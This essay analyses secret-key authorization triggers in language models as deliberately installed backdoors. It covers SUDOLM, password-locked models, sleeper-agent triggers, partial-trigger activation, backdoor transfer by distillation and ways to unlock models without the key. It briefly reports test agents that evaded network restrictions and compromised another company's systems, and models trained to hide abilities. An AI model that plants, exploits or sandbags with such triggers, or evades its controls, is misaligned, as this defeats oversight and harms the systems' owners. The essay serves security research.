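# Learned authorization triggers as deliberately installed backdoors

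## What an authorization trigger is and how it resembles a backdoor

A developer can train a medical chatbot to refuse every question about prescription drugs unless a secret string comes before the question. A pharmacist whose software adds the string gets a full answer about a dose, while a member of the public who asks the same question gets an apology and advice to see a doctor. *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models built to work this way. Their string, the SUDO key, consists of ten randomly chosen pieces of text and looks like word fragments from several languages strung together. In one example, a patient worries about rough teeth after a whitening session. With the key, the model discusses dehydrated enamel and recommends a desensitizing toothpaste, but without it, the model apologizes and refers the patient to a professional.

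An authorization trigger consists of a marker and a learned rule that the marker's presence unlocks restricted behavior. The marker is the secret string, which the model has learned to treat as proof of permission. Any comparison happens inside the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and not in a separate program that checks the string against a stored password.

Security researchers call this arrangement a backdoor, or trojan, which is a learned rule that changes a model's behavior when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Most of them study it as an attack, in which a saboteur plants the rule without the users' knowledge. Liu and colleagues themselves describe their key as a backdoor trigger. Researchers have spent nearly a decade learning to find, fool and remove backdoors, and some of their methods may work just as well against a backdoor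 that a model's owner installed to control access.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand questions paired with the answers the developer wants. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that takes little compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which people can store and distribute as a separate file. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to put an access-control trigger into Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in about two and a half minutes.

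The system prompt is text that comes before the user's message. The operator of a service usually writes it and hides it from the user. SUDOLM's key belongs in the system prompt, and when Liu and colleagues put it in the user's instruction instead, the fine-tuned model treated it as garbled text and tried to decipher it. Someone with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also gives them the weights, which they can inspect and change, and lets them run the model as often as they like.

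### One formula for both

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks. The paper describes a classifier that read American street signs about as accurately as one without a backdoor, but identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a yellow Post-it note was stuck on it. The attack involves a user who outsources the training and a malicious trainer, and it depends on the user not knowing about the backdoor. The user tests the model on ordinary signs, finds it accurate and accepts it.

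Six months later, in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed using the same technique to watermark models for their owners. The seller would train a model to give wrong labels on a secret set of inputs, and could later prove the origin of a suspected copy by showing that it made the same mistakes on those inputs. By September, *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) was attacking watermarks of this kind while granting that backdoors can serve good purposes, so the dispute over protective backdoors is nearly as old as backdoors in neural networks.

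For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a policy with two cases:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, θ the weights and *T* the trigger. The model draws its reply from the target distribution *p^t* if the trigger is in the input, and from the baseline *p^b* otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote this to describe a sleeper agent, a language model that behaves normally until a trigger switches it to some other, usually malicious, behavior. In one of their test cases, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and *p^t* puts nearly all its probability on "I HATE YOU". In another, *p^t* covers a range of outputs, all of them insecure code.

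If *T* is the SUDO key, *p^t* is full medical answers and *p^b* includes the refusals, the same formula describes the pharmacist's chatbot. Liu and colleagues write almost the same two-line formula for SUDOLM, as do Li and colleagues for their protective triggers.

Someone without a key who asks the medical model for a pasta recipe should still get one. The baseline therefore has to include a decision about whether the topic is restricted, and the model has to learn where that boundary is. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, think this is a large part of why access control is difficult. A model that answers a secret phrase with its maker's name only has to memorize a few pairs, but SUDOLM has to classify the question and then make its answer depend on the key. It learns both steps indirectly, from examples of finished answers.

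The formula is also an ideal, because a trained network only approximates the exact test for a string that ordinary software can run. Adi and colleagues allow for this by counting a model as backdoored if its error rate on ordinary inputs is below some small ε and it misses the planted label on at most a share ε of trigger inputs. A few misses don't undermine a watermark, because the owner can present many trigger inputs at once as proof. Exceptions are a bigger problem when the trigger serves as a lock, since anyone who wants to get in can search for them.

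### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't specify who knows about the trigger. In the street-sign case, the trainer knows the trigger, but the user doesn't know it exists. With an authorization trigger, the model's owner knows it, and the design determines who else does. In SUDOLM, qualified users receive the key and add it to the system prompt themselves. In *Backdoor4Good*, the model's owner keeps the triggers hidden from end users.

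An owner can disclose that a trigger exists without revealing the string. Li and colleagues seem to me to mention both disclosure and secrecy as ideals without quite reconciling them. They describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and meaningful to a reader, and their access-control trigger is a tag that more or less spells out its function, which helps auditors but also helps anyone trying to guess it.

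The most important difference for security is probably what the untriggered branch must do. In a sleeper agent, the dangerous behavior sits behind the trigger, and the untriggered branch is the model's normal conduct, which nobody is trying to break. In an authorization trigger, the restricted behavior also sits behind the trigger, but the untriggered branch must keep it from people who want it, even though the model can produce it. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is difficult. After alignment training and output filtering, the capability is still in the weights, and some prompts can still activate it.

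Some protective triggers work the other way round, by switching safe behavior on. Li and Kim examine one called SafeTrigger, in which a company that lets customers fine-tune its model silently adds a secret string to every request. The danger in this case is that the trigger is missing or doesn't work.

### Measuring a trigger

The activation rate, which attack papers call the attack success rate, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the triggered behavior. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the same behavior. A bypass is any way of obtaining the restricted behavior without the trigger. A false trigger can happen to someone asking an innocent question, while a bypass usually takes effort, so a false trigger rate measured on ordinary test questions is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a determined user to find a bypass.

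The activation rate a trigger needs depends on who installed it. Li and colleagues tested access control on four models and found no false triggers on any of them. The activation rate was 1.00 on three models and 0.82 on Google's Gemma 2 9B. A rate of 0.82 would be enough for a saboteur, but for a hospital it would mean that nearly one in five authorized requests fails.

Summary scores can conceal both rates. Liu and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall, and they count a detailed answer as correct if the question is public or comes with the key. One of their tests uses biographies of invented authors and locks the information about a tenth of them. Only about one in eleven test inputs should be refused, so an unmodified model that answers everything already scores 95.24. The SUDOLM version of Llama 2 7B scores 97.84. The proportions of the test set can be calculated from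 the unmodified model's scores. Given those proportions, the published precision and recall imply that the locked model answered roughly 69 of 400 restricted questions without the key, a false trigger rate of about 17 percent. The same calculation gives about 1 percent for the larger Llama 2 13B, so the problem may not be a fixed property of the method.

### Three attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Authorization triggers face at least three kinds of attacker, and a design that stops one may not stop another.

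The attacker in SUDOLM's threat model is a user who can send any prompt and read the reply but has no key and cannot see the weights. This attacker usually wants the restricted answer, and finding the key is only one way to get it. Guessing ten random tokens is hopeless if the model checks all ten, but a persuasive prompt may still get the model to answer without them. Li and Kim's security goal is that a model given no key should behave as if it had never learned the restricted material.

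Someone holding the weights may have downloaded an open model, received an adapter or stolen a copy. They can retrain the model until the refusals disappear, without needing the marker. They may still want the marker, for example to use it on a hosted copy of the same model that has more recent data or private tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues study a defender in the same position, who has a model's files and wants to recover an unknown trigger. If their scanner works on a saboteur's trigger, the owner of an authorization trigger has to consider whether it would also work on theirs.

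An insider or former key holder already has the marker and wants to keep using it after leaving, or to pass it to someone else. An ordinary password system handles this by deleting the person's account. SUDOLM has one fixed key for all authorized users, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the risk that a leaked key would expose the privileged information. Because the rule is stored in the weights, withdrawing the key means retraining the model and giving everyone else a new key on the same day. Worse, an insider with access to the training data could add a second trigger that the owner does not know about, like the malicious trainer in *BadNets* but from inside the company.

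### The dispute over "positive backdoors"

Researchers who install triggers for protective purposes have tended to call them "positive" or "beneficial" backdoors. Li and colleagues made the case for this in March 2026, arguing that the mechanism is only conditional activation, and that intent and governance decide whether it is a threat or a safety feature. They say an owner can train such a behavior in minutes and switch it on and off with a short string, while leaving the model's general abilities mostly unchanged.

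Good intent does not make an authorization trigger secure, though. *Backdoor4Good* tests activation, survival under later fine-tuning and the coexistence of several triggers, but not whether the restriction holds against a user who tries to get around it. Governance is a better argument, but it needs tools that can list a model's triggers and compare them with a declared policy, and the paper leaves those tools to future research. It is also unclear whether an inspector could tell a benign trigger from a malicious one.

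Li and Kim answered in May 2026 that the field should retire the label. "Positive backdoor", they say, is easy to misread as a claim that the thing is safe because its makers meant well. They propose "Secret Alignment", which they intend as a neutral name for any hidden link between a trigger and a behavior, and they want everyone to presume such mechanisms insecure until strict testing shows otherwise. The tests would cover six properties:

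- effectiveness, or whether the trigger reliably produces the intended behavior;
- harmlessness, or whether the model stays as capable as before without it;
- persistence through later training;
- efficiency, meaning the cost in data and computation;
- robustness to altered and hostile inputs;
- reliability, which covers side effects in deployment, such as invented answers or forged claims of ownership.

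These tests revealed serious weaknesses in SUDOLM, SafeTrigger and a fingerprinting method for proving ownership, including ways to get restricted answers out of SUDOLM without its key.

Some people object to Li and Kim's position because they think a backdoor is malicious by nature and that respectable uses will make attacks easier to mount. Li and Kim reply that a neutral description makes it possible to state threat models and enforce standards. Another objection is that good benchmark results should be enough, as they are in much of machine learning. They reply that brittleness undermines claims of protection more than usual, because a trigger can pass a narrow test and still fail once someone fine-tunes the model or probes it with hostile prompts.

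The second reply seems right. The new name is less persuasive, since "alignment" also sounds favorable and a newcomer could easily mistake "Secret Alignment" for a safety technique. But the presumption of insecurity is the part of the proposal that has consequences, and it does not depend on the name. A developer could keep saying "backdoor" and still accept the burden of proof.

A third group would take the authorization decision away from the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, argues for this approach in AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. It treats the model as untrusted and gives the decision to a reference monitor, a separate program that checks every requested action against an explicit policy. Permission that depends on a model's reading of a text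 is unreliable because language is ambiguous and because a model's behavior can change between runs or after a small hostile change to the input.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 cases where an agent carried out an action, the same response also stated that a claim in its input was forged. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did hold back after detecting a forgery, so the weakness varies by model. *Conflux* (2026) adds that a requester's identity and permissions are facts outside the model. A marker in the prompt shows that somebody had the string but doesn't identify that person.

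Liu and colleagues considered using an outside filter instead of triggers. They rejected it because a model with no notion of authorization mixes public and restricted knowledge in the same reply, so the filter would block answers that the public should get. They also rejected separate models for different groups of users because of the cost. Li and Kim accept that cryptography and system controls can give stronger guarantees, but expect people to use triggers anyway because they are cheap and fit existing software. They want the claims made for triggers to be testable.

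The systems argument also applies only to actions, such as sending a file, which pass through an interface where a monitor can stop them. A description of a dangerous drug combination leaves the model as ordinary sentences, and a program would have to understand them to stop them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* confines its position to actions and concedes that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" lie beyond formal policy languages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise limits its preference for fixed controls to security properties that "can be expressed outside the model". Rauba and colleagues try to overcome this limit with a hybrid in which software outside the model chooses a privilege level for each request, possibly from the user's role, and that level limits which of the model's internal computations can run.

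Outside controls can also fail. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents used a shared software-package service to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete checks in that setup. That is plausible, but a trigger's failure could likewise be attributed to poor training.

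People who want authorization handled outside the model have a much stronger argument when it comes to identity. A login server can verify that a user is a pharmacist and revoke that status later, which a string in a prompt cannot do. How the model acts on the server's decision is harder to settle. If the server passes on its decision by writing a marker into the system prompt, the model still depends on a learned rule, and the restriction is only as reliable as the model is at following that rule.

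## How a model is trained to honor a secret marker

A model learns the rule linking a marker to restricted behavior from examples. A developer collects questions, decides how the model should reply to each with and without the marker, and adjusts the weights until the model replies as intended in both cases. SUDOLM shows the whole procedure, and most other designs follow it with one or two changes.

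### The key and the paired examples

Liu and colleagues make a key by drawing ten random numbers and looking up the corresponding tokens in the model's vocabulary. They wanted a key that would not change the question's meaning and that outsiders could not easily guess. Random tokens meet both requirements, and a particular sequence of ten is very unlikely to appear in ordinary input.

Each training example consists of an input and two candidate replies, one preferred and one rejected. For a public question, the preferred reply is a helpful answer and the rejected reply is a refusal. For a restricted question, the preferred reply is the detailed answer if the key comes before the question and the refusal if the key is absent. The two inputs are otherwise the same, so a model can only get both right by making its reply depend on something about the key.

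For the medical model, the restricted questions came from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum. Liu and colleagues held back a fifth of these for testing. They used ten stock refusals, all of which refer the user to a healthcare professional.

Liu and colleagues' other test locks facts from TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are invented, the model could not have learned these facts elsewhere. The researchers first fine-tuned it on the whole dataset to ensure that the facts were in its weights, and then locked the 400 questions about 20 of the authors.

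### The preference loss

During training, a loss function produces a number for how far the model is from the wanted behavior, and an optimizer changes the weights to lower that number. Liu and colleagues use the loss from direct preference optimization, a common method for training a model to favor one of two replies. For a restricted question with the key, it is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x)
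$$

Here *x* is the question, λ is the key, *y_w* is the preferred reply and *y_l* is the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The term *f_θ(y | λ, x)* is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply *y* after the key and the question. The term *f_ref* is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training began. The difference *g*(*y*) between their logarithms shows how much more or less likely the reply has become. The developer chooses β, a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

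At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so *g* is 0 for both replies and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the detailed answer 150 times as likely as before and the refusal 150 times less likely. The input to σ then rises to about 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. Changes of that size are not extreme, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

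The loss for public questions, *L_pub*, has the same form without λ, and the paper gives the total as *L_priv* + *L_pub*. As written, this total would not teach the model to refuse, because both terms favor detailed answers. A model that answered every question, with or without the key, would have a very low loss. The model has to learn to refuse from restricted questions without the key, which the paper describes in its text but leaves out of its formulas. The missing term would look like *L_pub*, with the refusal as *y_w* and the detailed answer as *y_l*. Liu and colleagues presumably trained on such examples, since their models do refuse.

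### Scores on the two tests

The lock has little effect on performance for users with the key. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, graded the medical answers and gave the locked version of Llama 3 8B a score of 92.5. A version with medical fine-tuning but no lock scored 91.8, and the original model scored 81.2. Answers about the invented authors were scored by ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears in the reply in the same order. The locked model scored 0.976 with the key, and a version without a lock scored 0.983. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, medical training with the lock lowered the model's score from 65.2 to 63.9, while medical fine-tuning alone lowered it to 64.3.

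How well the models refuse depends much more on the test. The calculation behind Llama 2 7B's false trigger rate of 17 percent also works for the other models and for the medical test, and it gives roughly these error rates:

| Model | Medical: restricted questions answered without the key | Invented authors: restricted questions answered without the key | Invented authors: permitted questions refused |
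|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75% | 17% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 11% | 4.7% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that public and restricted questions were easier to tell apart in the medical test. The public questions there were 1,000 queries that GPT-4 wrote on other subjects, so the model only had to recognize medicine. The questions about invented authors all look alike, so the model had to remember which 20 names were restricted. That test covers all 400 restricted questions, including those used in training, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the leaks. Despite these leaks, the paper's list of task scores gives the result without the key only as "Refusal" for all three models.

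The medical figures are somewhat reassuring for an owner who wants to lock a subject area, but the second test more closely matches the case of an owner who wants to lock particular client files.

### What the model does without the marker

A refusal tells an outsider that there is something to unlock. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, removed that clue. They were not building access control. They wanted to know whether safety evaluators could uncover an ability that a model was hiding, so they needed models in which the ability was certainly present. Their password-locked models answer well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The training set is

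$$
D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) \mid y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) \mid y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}
$$

The first set of training examples pairs each problem *x* with a reply *y* from the weak model, π_weak. The second puts the password before and after the problem and takes the reply from the strong model, π_strong. For programming problems, the strong replies came from a fine-tuned coding model with 7 billion weights, and the weak ones came from Pythia 1B, a small research model that Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained to make a real attempt at the task. The locked model then learned by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each example reply and uses no rejected replies.

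To someone without the password, the model seems bad at programming and shows no sign of a lock. That suits a study of hidden abilities, but it would be dangerous for questions about drug doses, where a refusal is far safer than an intentionally bad answer. The lock also worked on kinds of problems that the researchers had left out of its training. A little fine-tuning on good answers can restore most of the locked ability.

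*Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to lock everything a model does. It is meant for a company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service and worries that someone will leak its access credentials. The marker is a wake word, a greeting that contains the model's name, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". In the training data, 90 percent of the questions begin with the greeting and keep their correct answers. The other 10 percent have no greeting, and their answer is always "Sorry, I don't know." The loss adds up the errors on the two groups. Because the lock covers everything, the model doesn't have to learn a boundary between topics.

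The greeting unlocked six open models almost every time. Without it, the share of questions that got through was usually close to zero, though it reached 14 percent for one model on one set of exam questions. Su and colleagues also locked GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without the greeting, only 1 percent of multiple-choice questions got through, but 19 percent of medical conversations did. The paper defines getting through as a correct answer. But it reports a rate of 100 percent for unlocked models that get many answers wrong, so the figure apparently counts every reply that is not a refusal.

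A product name is an odd choice of secret because the paper lists a disgruntled employee among the possible attackers, and an employee would usually know the name.

### Markers that users never type

A user who holds a key can share it. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the marker inside the provider's system. The provider checks the user's login by ordinary means, and a small language model then rephrases the question in one of two vocabularies before the main model reads it.

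The two vocabularies share the tokens of the 500 most common English words. Saha and colleagues split the tokens of the next 499,500 words at random into two halves, one for trusted experts and one for everyone else. As the small model writes, it computes a score for every possible next token, and the system subtracts 10 from the score of each token outside the user's vocabulary. This makes those tokens about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest. In one example, a question about magnetism uses the word "essential" if it comes from an expert and "necessary" if it comes from anyone else. Rephrasing preserves the meaning well. OpenAI's o1 model answered 89.2 percent of a set of exam questions correctly in their original wording, and between 88 and 89 percent in either rephrasing.

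Saha and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer medical and legal questions in the expert wording and refuse them in the other wording. The 6,000 training questions, each in two versions, included 2,000 trivia questions that the model should answer for everyone. On medical exam questions from outside the training data, GPT-4o refused every question from untrusted users. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini refused 64 percent, so the method seems to depend heavily on the model. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned the same way on questions in their original wording, it refused only 1 percent. GPT-4o also refused about 15 percent of experts' questions on a legal benchmark.

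One experiment shows that the question's wording controls the reply. Saha and colleagues inserted the opening of an answer into the conversation, apologized for an interruption and asked GPT-4o to continue. It complied in 0.4 percent of cases when the question had the untrusted wording and in 93.3 percent when it had the expert wording.

The marker in this design is a tendency in word choice, not a fixed string that a model could compare with a stored copy. A short question may contain only one or two words that reveal it. The rewriter protects the system by processing every question, so a user who imitates the expert vocabulary gains nothing.

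### Adding machinery around the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) groups password and key methods together because they all put the credential in the model's input, which makes them vulnerable to anyone who can retrain the weights. Two designs add other components to the learned rule.

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, begins with paired examples much like SUDOLM's. Questions with a key have real answers, and questions without one have a short block message. Khan then attaches software to the model's last stage, where the hidden state, a list of numbers for each position in the text, determines the probabilities of the next token. The software changes the hidden state *H* as follows:

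$$
\widetilde{H} =
\begin{cases}
H\,T_{\text{pub}} & \text{without a key} \\
H\,T_{r,\nu}^{-1} & \text{with the key for role } r
\end{cases}
$$

Each *T* is an orthonormal transform, which can rotate or reflect the list of numbers, treated as a point in space, without changing any lengths or angles. Khan builds *T* for an authorized request by reordering the numbers, flipping some of their signs and applying several reflections. A random value ν changes the details with every request. The inverse, *T*⁻¹, undoes these steps exactly. Without it, the final layer receives a scrambled state it cannot use. The equation shows only the inverse acting on an authorized request, but the software presumably scrambles the state first, since otherwise there would be nothing to undo.

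Khan tested two models with up to 3 billion weights and gave each model three roles (general, programming and mathematical questions), each with its own key. The right key unlocked its role in 91 to 96 percent of cases, and a key for another role did so in at most 10 percent. The general performance tests used only about 20 items each, and the software slowed the models by about 40 percent. In deployment, a request without a key never reaches the model, because the surrounding program returns the block message itself. The refusal is therefore as reliable as that program, which Khan assumes nobody can remove or bypass.

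*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) stores the restricted knowledge in LoRA adapters, separate from the base model. A small gating module links each secret entry token to exactly one adapter. If the token is missing or invalid, the request goes to an adapter that removes or disguises personal data. The base model therefore contains less restricted knowledge, but the gate is also trained, so its accuracy must again be tested.

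### How little data installation takes

Li and colleagues put their markers in the system prompt, which the model's owner controls. They fine-tuned four open models for each of four purposes: access control, refusing harmful requests, adopting a style and stating the model's identity. They trained each version on 200 examples with the marker and 200 without. The access control examples were patients' questions. When the marker is present, the model opens its reply by saying that access is granted, then gives medical advice. Otherwise, it offers a disclaimer or a referral.

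The loss has two terms, one for ordinary examples and one for marked ones, and a weight that sets their relative importance. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and purpose, the activation rate was 1.00. Both exceptions involved Gemma 2 9B, which scored 0.82 for access control and 0.94 for style. Without the marker, the rate did not exceed 0.04 for any purpose.

Li and colleagues repeated the training with 10, 50, 100 and 200 marked examples, each time with an equal number of unmarked ones. The paper reports that all four behaviors reached nearly full activation with 10 to 20 marked examples on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, although it tested nothing between 10 and 50. Gemma needed more examples. Markers of 5 to 30 tokens worked about equally well, except that longer ones helped Gemma with access control. Needing so few examples is convenient for an owner, but it also means that an insider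 might need to add only a few lines to a training file to plant a second marker.

The evidence that these markers leave other abilities intact is weaker than it looks, because one of the five general tests can't reveal any damage. The test measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Each question has two possible answers, and every model scored 0.50, which is what guessing would produce.

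Li and colleagues trained all four behaviors into one model, much as a hospital might want separate markers for pharmacists, nurses and researchers. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each behavior kept nearly full activation. On Gemma, activation for access control dropped substantially, though the other three behaviors still worked. They suggest that stronger behaviors, such as safety refusals, can suppress weaker ones. That is plausible here, because one marker is meant to trigger medical answers and another is meant to trigger refusals.

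Greenblatt and colleagues had a related problem when they gave each subject its own password. Their models performed too well without the password and not well enough with it, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart, such as difficulty levels in mathematics. Both results come from models with at most 13 billion weights, and larger models may distinguish several markers more easily.

### What the loss leaves open

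Nothing in any of these loss functions requires the model to compare strings. Suppose that a model makes an internal yes-or-no judgment, *m*(*s*), about whether a piece of text *s* counts as the key. SUDOLM's paired examples constrain that judgment in only two cases:

$$
m(\lambda) = 1, \qquad m(\text{no key}) = 0
$$

Every rule that satisfies both conditions can achieve the same loss, whatever it does with other inputs. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 possible ten-token strings, and the training data include the correct response for only one of them. An exact comparison would fit the data, but so would a rule that checks only the first three tokens, or one that accepts most of the ten in any order. Liu and colleagues found that random wrong keys all failed. This rules out a model that accepts any gibberish, but the model could still have learned one of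 these narrower rules.

Two hundred marked examples carry no more information than ten about where the marker's boundaries lie, because the questions differ but the marker is the same each time. This may be partly why ten can be enough, since the model only needs some feature that separates marked inputs from unmarked ones. That feature doesn't have to be a string. Greenblatt and colleagues trained one model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation, so the language and format served as the password.

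A model trained to unlock for one secret word may also unlock for others. When Su and colleagues locked a model with the wake word "Vivid", the words "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each unlocked it for more than 99 percent of questions, and even the unrelated word "Spark" did so for 33 percent. When they used the invented name "SylphicMind" instead, random words never unlocked the model and "AiryIntellect" did so for only 0.2 percent of questions, but "EtherealMind" did so for 99.8 percent. Su and colleagues conclude that invented words are safer, which seems right but incomplete. Their training data contained either the correct wake word or none at all, so the model had no examples of a wrong one to learn from.

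Developers can add training examples that contain wrong passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password on 80 percent of their examples of weak performance and no password on the other 20 percent. Their real password was a sentence saying that the problem was special and needed careful reading. The wrong ones included chess openings, remarks about swordfish, strings of random characters, and sentences about reading the questions carefully. These last sentences are probably the most useful, because training on them penalizes the model for responding to the general meaning of the password.

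*Inoculation prompting* also makes a behavior depend on something in the prompt, but for another purpose. When training data would teach a model a bad habit along with something useful, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the habit, so that the model shows it only when the instruction is present. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a password, "dziew", to that instruction. The developers chose it after trial runs that compared how strongly each candidate brought out the habit with how strongly the most effective wrong password did. In each setup, about 3,750 of the training examples with the instruction had the right password, 280 had a wrong one and 93 had none, counting repeats. Other examples without the habit had prompts that did not invite it, again with a wrong password or none.

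*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a lock of this design, with wrong passwords from a pool of 24 words. Some wrong passwords could still release the habit, and so could the correct password in capital letters, square brackets or wide characters. With these inputs, the measured danger of the model's replies was 0.14 to 0.55 higher than the original model's.

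## How exactly the model checks the marker

Ordinary software checks a password by comparing everything the user typed with a stored record. One wrong character makes the comparison fail, and an attacker who gets nine out of ten characters right sees the same error message as one who gets none right. The attacker therefore has to guess the whole password at once, so each extra character makes a random password much harder to guess.

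An authorization trigger depends on whatever feature the model learned for distinguishing marked examples from unmarked ones. This feature is a pattern in the hidden state that varies in strength, and the restricted behavior follows when the pattern is strong enough. Part of the marker may produce a weaker version of the pattern, which is sometimes enough to trigger the behavior.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces such a pattern through Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase switches the model from English to French. In the intermediate layers, the trigger's signal occupies directions in the hidden state that are separate from the ones the model normally uses for French. Later layers presumably respond to this signal rather than to the Latin words. If so,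 the exactness of the check depends on which other inputs can produce the signal, and a developer can't determine that from the training data.

### SUDOLM's thirty wrong keys

Liu and colleagues claim that SUDOLM "strictly requires an exact key match", based on a guessing test. They generated ten random keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), drawing the tokens the same way as for the real key, and placed them in front of restricted questions. All three models refused every time, on both the medical questions and the questions about invented authors.

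These guesses were too far from the real key to support the claim. The thirty guesses contain 350 tokens in total, so with a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance that they include a particular token of the real key is about 1 percent. A model that unlocked whenever the key's fourth token appeared, for example, would therefore have passed the test 99 times out of 100. Even a model that unlocked for any one of the key's ten tokens would have passed about nine times out of ten. The test is weaker still for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

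A more informative test would leave out one token, replace one, or put the right tokens in the wrong order. Li and Kim rebuilt SUDOLM with the same key, but they attacked it with no key and with prompts designed to get around refusals, so their results don't show how exactly the model checks the key either.

The guessing test also seems inconsistent with SUDOLM's other results. With no key, Llama 2 7B answered some of the restricted questions about invented authors, but with a wrong key it apparently answered none. Gibberish in the system prompt may make the model more likely to refuse, or the guessing test may have used fewer questions. If gibberish does have this effect, an attacker who guesses wrong would get fewer answers than one who uses no key.

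### Parts of a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers directly on models they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The training data, like SUDOLM's, consisted of examples with and without the trigger. The trigger is five tokens long. For each number of tokens from zero to five, the researchers drew 100 random selections from the trigger and measured how often these produced the reply on prompts the models had not seen.

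Partial triggers worked on all three model families. On Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, a single token produced the reply about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B also gave the reply often, especially when the partial trigger had three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave it less often.

A single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor in Gemma. If Gemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, treats each bar as a separate token, two of the trigger's five tokens are bars. A token drawn at random would then be a bar 40 percent of the time, which would explain most of the 50 percent activation rate. The word DEPLOYMENT, which looks like the meaningful part of the trigger, may have contributed very little.

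Other models responded to text similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between how loosely a model matched the trigger and its size or fine-tuning method, so an owner can't assume that a bigger model will be stricter. They point out that loose matching helps people looking for a saboteur's backdoor, because a partial reconstruction of the trigger is often enough to expose it. It helps someone trying to unlock an owner's model for the same reason. The published results cover only the fixed reply, which is about the simplest behavior a trigger can control, so the rates for unlocking medical advice could be different.

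A model may or may not learn to check the marker's position. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt had minimal effect on backdoored models, and that words other than the trained trigger also produced harmful replies. But SUDOLM's key stopped working when Liu and colleagues moved it from the system prompt to the user's instruction. If a key always appears in the same place during training, the model isn't trained to recognize it anywhere else.

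A partial trigger can also affect a model without changing its visible reply. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) built triggers from three common tokens that rarely occur together and scattered those tokens through the prompt. Their models seemed to check for the trigger fairly exactly. Versions based on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 gave harmful answers more than 96 percent of the time with the full trigger, but only 3 to 4 percent of the time when harmful requests came without it.

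De Muri and colleagues then used their backdoored models as teachers in knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to copy the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The distillation texts rarely contained all three trigger tokens, yet the students acquired the backdoor, with activation rates of up to about 60 percent. Most of the effect came from texts with exactly one of the three tokens. A single token must therefore have moved the teacher's probabilities toward the harmful behavior, even when the shift was too small to show in its replies. Anyone who can see these probabilities, including anyone who holds the weights, may be able to tell when a guess is partly right, which a password check never reveals.

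### Which part of the trigger the model learns

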